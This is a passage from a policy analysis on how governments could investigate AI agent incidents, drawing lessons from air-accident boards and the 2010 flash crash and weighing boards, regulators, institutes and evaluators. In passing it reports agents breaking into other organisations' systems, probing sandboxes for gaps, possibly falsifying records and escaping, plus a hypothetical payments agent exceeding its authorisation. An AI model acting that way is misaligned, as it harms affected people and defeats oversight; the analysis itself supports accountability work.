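Five months of investigation in 2010 did not settle what caused the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating prices by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. The 2010 explanation had not mentioned this kind of manipulation. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, although economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

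Share trading had been especially hard to reconstruct because it took place on many exchanges, whose records did not identify customers consistently. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore ordered the industry to build the consolidated audit trail, which records each order across all the exchanges, from the customer's request, through any changes, to the final trade. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time so that investigators can put events in order.

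It took far longer than planned. The SEC approved the design in 2016, the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The central database was expected to cost no more than about $55 million a year to run, but by 2024 its annual budget had passed $200 million, not counting brokers' own reporting costs. In 2025, after long criticism over privacy and security, the SEC dropped the requirement to report most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. The same year, a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing the costs.

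The SEC had a useful tool much sooner. In 2013 it began using a commercial system, under a contract worth about $2.5 million, that collected the exchanges' public data feeds and some of their proprietary ones. The system could not identify customers, but it let staff reconstruct a burst of trading quickly. Governments could likewise start by recording a few common fields for agents, such as time, model version, agent identifier and tool call. If they wait for a shared database of everything agents do, investigators could have nothing to work with for a decade.

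### How far aviation is a guide

| | Airliners | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Crash-resistant and built to a common standard | Logs differ by product, and companies may delete them within weeks |
| Makers | A few manufacturers and licensed airlines | A few companies lead on models, but many others build and run agents |
| Discovery | A crash is hard to miss | The victim may notice nothing |
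| Rate of change | One design can fly for decades | A new model can replace an old one within months |
| Deliberate interference | Rare | Common, and the agent itself may falsify records |
| Reconstruction | Wreckage, simulators and test flights | The same model can run again, if the company kept it |

The lack of a standard recorder for AI agents is a serious weakness, but it is a poor reason to delay investigating incidents. Congress first told a government department to investigate air accidents in 1926, and American rules did not require flight recorders on large airliners until the late 1950s. Until then, investigators worked with the evidence they had, and their failures helped to show what a recorder needed to capture. Even now, recorders sometimes fail to preserve evidence. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder overwrote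 the audio of the accident because nobody switched it off in time.

The pace of change in AI is a harder problem. A finding about an airliner's design may protect passengers for 20 years, so taking a year to get it right is worthwhile. If an investigation of an agent took 363 days, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the report appeared. The NTSB's urgent recommendations are therefore a better example for AI investigators to follow than its final reports. In the Washington case, the NTSB asked for changes to the helicopter route after 37 days, long before it finished explaining the collision. An AI investigator could likewise tell developers to close a gap in their sandboxes while still studying why the agents had looked for one.

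The NTSB's party system, which relies on help from manufacturers' engineers, is harder to use when someone may have caused the incident deliberately. The NTSB can usually assume that those engineers want to understand the crash, and the FBI takes the lead when the attorney general decides that a crash may have been a deliberate crime. In an agent case, investigators may need weeks to learn whether anyone acted deliberately. They can still use the developer's engineers, as the NTSB uses Boeing's, but they need their own people who can repeat the important tests. This is more feasible than it sounds because investigators can replay an agent incident, which they can't do with a crash like the Washington collision.

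Company secrets are a smaller obstacle than AI developers tend to suggest. Aircraft makers have them too, and the U.S. Code allows the NTSB to publish a trade secret when this is necessary to protect health and safety, even if the owner objects. The NTSB must first notify the owner and give it a chance to comment.

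## Which institutions could investigate agent incidents?

After the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate it, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They were writing about the United States, where lawmakers and researchers have since proposed several ways to fill the gap. The main options are:

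- stronger units inside existing regulators and attorneys general's offices
- a dedicated investigation board
- a national AI institute that serves as a laboratory for other authorities
- private evaluators whose access and protection the law guarantees
- joint teams from several states or countries

The table compares the arrangements on six points. Candour means how freely a company and its staff would talk to the investigators. The ratings are estimates, because most of the arrangements exist only as proposals.

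| | Power to compel evidence | Technical depth | Independence | Speed | Cost | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in existing agencies | Strong | Low, unless they borrow experts | Good towards companies, though many attorneys general face elections | Can act the same day | Low for one office, high if every office builds its own | Poor |
| Investigation board | Strong, if the law grants subpoenas | High once it has hired | Good on paper | Years to create, then days | Perhaps $14 million a year | Good, if the law protects interviews |
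| National institute as laboratory | None of its own | High | Mixed, since it may have tested the same model before release | Fast once it has the evidence | Moderate, mostly staff and computing | Fairly good |
| Private evaluators with legal access | Only what the law gives them | High | Weakest | Fastest, if they are already inside | Low for the public | Good at first |
| Joint teams | The members' combined powers | Whatever the members can pool | Mixed | Slow, unless they agree terms in advance | Lowest for each member | Poor |

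### Stronger units in existing agencies

Existing agencies can start investigating agent incidents immediately. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, urged Congress at a December 2 House hearing to "put our existing laws to work". Chilson argued that incidents like the one at Hugging Face "trace back to human decisions". People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, so the law can require them to take reasonable care. He wants agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to act more aggressively.

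The question of intent makes criminal hacking charges difficult, but it doesn't arise in Chilson's argument, because a careless company can be liable for harm it never meant to cause. The FTC can also demand information before it has a case. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots. Private groups can also sue. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The group is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

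A court cannot decide whether a company took reasonable care without knowing what its AI agents did and what its staff knew. California already had subpoena power, but says it received little beyond public material and redacted messages. Existing law gives authorities plenty of grounds for asking questions, but does not provide them with people who can tell whether the answers are complete.

Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, raised a different objection at the December hearing. He said a regulation may take two or three years to develop, and by then the technology will probably look entirely different. This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against hiring investigators, who can use the same subpoenas and computers to investigate whatever agents companies are running at the time.

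Some states are adding capacity to existing agencies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from some rules while officials watch how their products perform. Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, has drafted an investigation procedure for that office, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* Under her procedure, officials, developers and industry experts would look for root causes together, as air accident investigators do. Companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings.

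Utah could try this at little cost, and companies that want the exemptions would have a reason to agree. But the exemptions would give the state no leverage over developers that never apply for them. The plan is still a proposal, and Sipics thinks a national version is "a ways off".

These agencies will struggle to get candid interviews, even if they have strong technical skills, because engineers are unlikely to speak openly about their mistakes to an attorney general who may soon sue their company. An office could separate its technical investigators from its litigators, but a company's lawyers would probably assume that anything said to the investigators would reach the litigators.

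### A dedicated investigation board

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an investigative safety board in 2024, before the 2026 incidents.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most developed version in September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with these features:

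- five members, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party
- power to subpoena witnesses
- its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts
- authority to study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight
- reviews that do not assign legal fault or liability

The bill's weak point is its scope. The board would review agent attacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and the government could argue either way about whether a platform for sharing models counts as critical infrastructure. The board might therefore have to argue about its jurisdiction over the incident that prompted the bill. The bill could avoid this by basing the board's jurisdiction on unauthorised access to anyone's systems.

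A review that assigns no fault should make companies less defensive, but unless the law also protects interviews, a state could use an engineer's account in the board's report to plan a lawsuit. The board would also coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department promotes American business. Fixed terms may not protect the board's members from being removed by the president, who fired the vice chairman of the NTSB in 2025.

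The board need not be expensive. Forty staff at $250,000 each, including pensions and overheads, would cost $10 million a year. Ten inquiries as large as the outside inquiry at OpenAI would need about $4 million of computing. The $14 million total is about a tenth of the NTSB's budget, but it excludes the secure offices and machines the board would need.

One fair criticism of a board is that it would duplicate work. OpenAI has already dealt with attorneys general, senators, a private lawsuit and its own outside researchers over the July attack, and each new inquiry takes engineers away from repairs. Arnold and Llerena propose opening an investigation only on clear triggers, confining it to the incident and giving one agency priority. Priority would help with collecting evidence, since the lead agency could secure the records once and pass identical copies to the others. But it would work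 badly if everyone else had to wait for the lead agency, because a customer who has lost money should not have to wait a year for a refund while a board studies the model's training.

A permanent body may also be hard to justify if agent incidents are rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems because small faults combine in ways the designers did not foresee. Fixing each fault separately therefore never removes the risk entirely. The theory does not predict how often such failures will happen, so the run of incidents at several companies in 2026 is better evidence that a permanent body would have enough to do.

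In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Bipartisan support matters because the new Democratic majorities will still need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto. House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LaCasse reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

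Until a board exists, Congress may be the nearest substitute. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. House Democrats have promised investigations in the new year. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas but have few technical staff, and their members may be more interested in confronting a chief executive than in reading agent transcripts.

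### A national institute as a shared laboratory

Britain and the United States already have public institutes that test leading AI models. Neither has a legal power to investigate an incident.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department |
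| Mandate | Research the risks of advanced AI, test models and advise the government | Test models for risks to national security, assess foreign systems and help develop voluntary standards |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Power to demand records or punish | None | None |

The UK institute has a team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, but the team does research and leaves investigations to the police. CAISI took its present name in June 2025, when the Commerce Department made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The following month, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to help develop standards and response frameworks for AI incidents. The plan also mentioned "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that a response team takes to a site. CAISI can usefully help other teams prepare,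 but that role does not entitle it to obtain transcripts.

Either institute could do the technical analysis for other authorities. An attorney general would obtain the records by subpoena and send them to the institute, whose engineers would search the transcripts and run the replays. The institute would report what the agent did and how sure the engineers were of the cause. The attorney general would then decide whether anyone had broken the law. If all 50 states built their own seven-person teams instead, they would need 350 people, ten times as many as METR employs.

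A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, comes closest to providing such a laboratory. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Violators would have a week to comply before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. The agency would run a secure test-bed, which other federal agencies could use if they covered the cost.

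If the agency kept each model, investigators could run the exact version involved in a later incident without asking its developer for a copy. But most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so a duty tied to release would not have covered it. The bill would open the test-bed to federal agencies, infrastructure operators and qualified researchers, but not to state attorneys general. It would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would write evaluation methods and best practices but would not conduct investigations.

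Others want public laboratories mainly for testing. Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill that would have NIST and the Energy Department set up AI security test-beds with federal laboratories and private companies. The same equipment could replay incidents, so adding investigations to the laboratories' duties might cost relatively little.

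Having the same institute test models and investigate incidents has drawbacks. An institute that tested a model before release and found nothing alarming would have a reason to blame the customer's scaffold if the model later caused harm. To guard against this, another country's institute could check the findings whenever the home institute had approved the model. Companies might also stop volunteering models for testing if the results could end up with a prosecutor. Parliament or Congress could remove this problem by making access compulsory.

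### A federal incident database

A database could show investigators which incidents deserve attention and whether the same failure has occurred elsewhere. The government now typically learns about AI failures from the media, according to one supporter of a database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*.

Warner's bill would have NIST create a public database of AI incidents within a year. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could report incidents voluntarily. NIST would link reports of the same event and look for causes in the system, its deployment and the way people operated it. The database would leave out the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, though the bill does not give the developer a veto.

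To encourage honesty, the bill would shield the original reports from public records requests and let companies share information without losing legal privilege or trade secret protection. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar voluntary hub, partly inspired by aviation's confidential reporting system. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

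Pilots have a personal reason to report, because a report can save them from a penalty. Warner's bill offers AI companies no such protection, and the companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part. CSET proposes a hybrid system of mandatory and voluntary reports. For example, companies could be required to report any break-in by their agents and receive protection for near misses that they volunteer.

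Companies might report less honestly to a database run by an agency that can also change their practices. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency of incidents and that the agency then help amend their safety procedures. This would lead to safety changes sooner than a public database would. But a developer that expects each report to bring new obligations will be tempted to describe its incidents as minor.

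### Private evaluators with legal access and protection

Private evaluators have done the most detailed outside work on agent incidents so far. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate subcommittee on September 30 that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. His written evidence covered the July attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. METR had examined the attack on terms that OpenAI set, so the senators' best independent witness had depended on OpenAI's consent.

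METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and examine the worst cases in depth, but it has not asked for legal powers. It would prefer independent researchers to run these investigations, or at least review them, The Decoder reports.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. The principles on embedded evaluators and on testing and auditing would directly help investigators. The other three cover risk assessments, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. Anthropic has begun working voluntarily with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei notes that a White House accord with the industry advocated similar steps.

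An embedded evaluator could have seen OpenAI's alert on June 27 and asked why the test was still running. But a company that invites evaluators can also send them away. For an investigation, the law would need to guarantee several things that METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate or did without:

- access that the company cannot narrow or withdraw while the inquiry is under way
- a right to publish findings, with an independent referee for disputes over secrets
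- protection from lawsuits when evaluators report a danger to the authorities
- appointment by a public body, so that the company does not choose who examines it

The EU has part of this capacity, since its AI Office can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Two proposals in the United States are not yet law. In November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would establish channels for companies to work with the government and outside researchers on safety, and impose civil penalties for violations. Johnson reports that Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that Congress should also give evaluators the access they need to check companies' safeguards.

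The most serious objection is capture, in which an industry gains control of its overseers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should police themselves and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow down. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) says the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

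A company's interest in a proposal is a good reason to check the details, but not enough to decide whether outsiders should have access. The critics would be right if Congress let each company choose its evaluator, pay it and edit the result. Public appointment and a right to publish would remove much of that influence, but not the social ties that form because evaluators and AI developers hire from the same small group of people. Public bodies have this problem too. Warner's Risk Board would include experts who work for AI developers, although they would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly benefit them or their employers.

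Engineers may talk freely to a METR evaluator working inside their company, but they will stop if prosecutors can later make the evaluator repeat every conversation. If the law instead protects those conversations, a company may be tempted to discuss its worst problems only with the evaluator. A reasonable compromise would protect conversations but not records, so that a court could still obtain the record of an alert even if engineers had discussed it with an evaluator.

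Smaller firms worry about the cost of an investigation. The computing bill for an inquiry like the one at OpenAI would ruin many businesses that run an agent on someone else's model. The law could require only the developers of the most capable models to accept evaluators. Other firms would have to keep their logs and record the model version. The public authority would pay for any investigation, but these firms would still pay their own lawyers, which may be the larger expense for a firm that did nothing wrong.

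### Joint teams across states and countries

Agents can operate across borders more easily than investigators can. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not tell him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox, according to Johnson. The Australian authorities could examine the portal, but the agents' transcripts were in another country. A joint team could have compared the portal's records with the transcripts.

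Data protection regulators have shown that joint teams can work. In June 2024, the British and Canadian regulators opened a joint investigation of a breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. They published their findings a year later, and Britain fined the company £2.31 million. Canada's commissioner could not impose fines, so the partnership gave Canadians a more forceful inquiry than they could have had alone. However, a year is a long time for an AI agent case, and the teams would need to agree beforehand on who preserves which evidence and who may see it.

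Little groundwork exists for investigating agent incidents. Several national AI institutes tested agents together in 2025, which gave them some common methods but no power to investigate. The White House has taken steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China, according to Amodei. Either country could use a hotline to warn the other of an escaped agent, but neither government is likely to hand over its companies' transcripts.

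In the United States, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah formed an AI task force in November 2025, with OpenAI and Microsoft among its first members. Such companies can help officials understand the technology, but if several attorneys general shared a technical team that investigated these companies, it could not let them take part in its work on those cases.

The federal government may resist a larger role for states. In March 2026, President Trump released a framework that asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) responded by promoting a States' Right to Regulate AI Act. Companies can fairly object to following 50 different sets of safety rules and to giving 50 offices the same transcripts in different formats. But Congress could set one national safety standard and still let states investigate harm to their residents. If states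 lost that power before a federal investigator existed, agent incidents would receive less scrutiny than in 2026, when states served most of the known subpoenas.

### One incident in the hands of two institutions

Suppose a payments company with 150 employees offers its customers an agent that pays their bills. One night the agent moves $2.4 million out of the savings of 1,200 customers to pay off their loans early, though they had authorised it to pay only monthly instalments. The agent uses a large developer's model through an API, and the developer deletes its records after 30 days.

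The company would have to act first. US rules on electronic payments normally give it ten business days to investigate an error a customer reports, or 45 days if it credits the customer's account in the meantime.

State authorities would probably follow within days, because some customers would complain to them. The attorney general could write to the company and the developer that afternoon, demanding that they preserve their records. The department that licenses payment companies could inspect the company's books and threaten its licence. No state has that much leverage over a developer's internal tests. The two offices could press for refunds within weeks, and the logs would show that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

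They would lack the means to find out why. If the developer had updated its model a week earlier, they would need the old version and perhaps several hundred replays of the incident to learn whether the update caused it. They might settle with the company over its weak controls and never discover that 40 other firms' agents had the same fault.

Markey's board would probably never open the case, because a payments company of this size is hardly critical infrastructure and nobody hacked it. Even with a wider remit, the board could not examine every misdirected payment, so it might step in only after a second state reported the same pattern. Its engineers could then demand the right model, run the replays and warn every firm that used it, but the board could not order a refund. If it started after day 30, it would also depend on the attorney general having demanded that the developer preserve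 its records.

Another of Warner's proposals, the AI AGENT Act, would make the state's legal case easier. According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts or credit cards would have to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means putting the user's interests first. The state might then need to prove only that the agent had worked against its customers, not why. To find out why, the attorney general could ask CAISI to run the replays, but CAISI does not have to accept the case and cannot force the developer to supply the old model.
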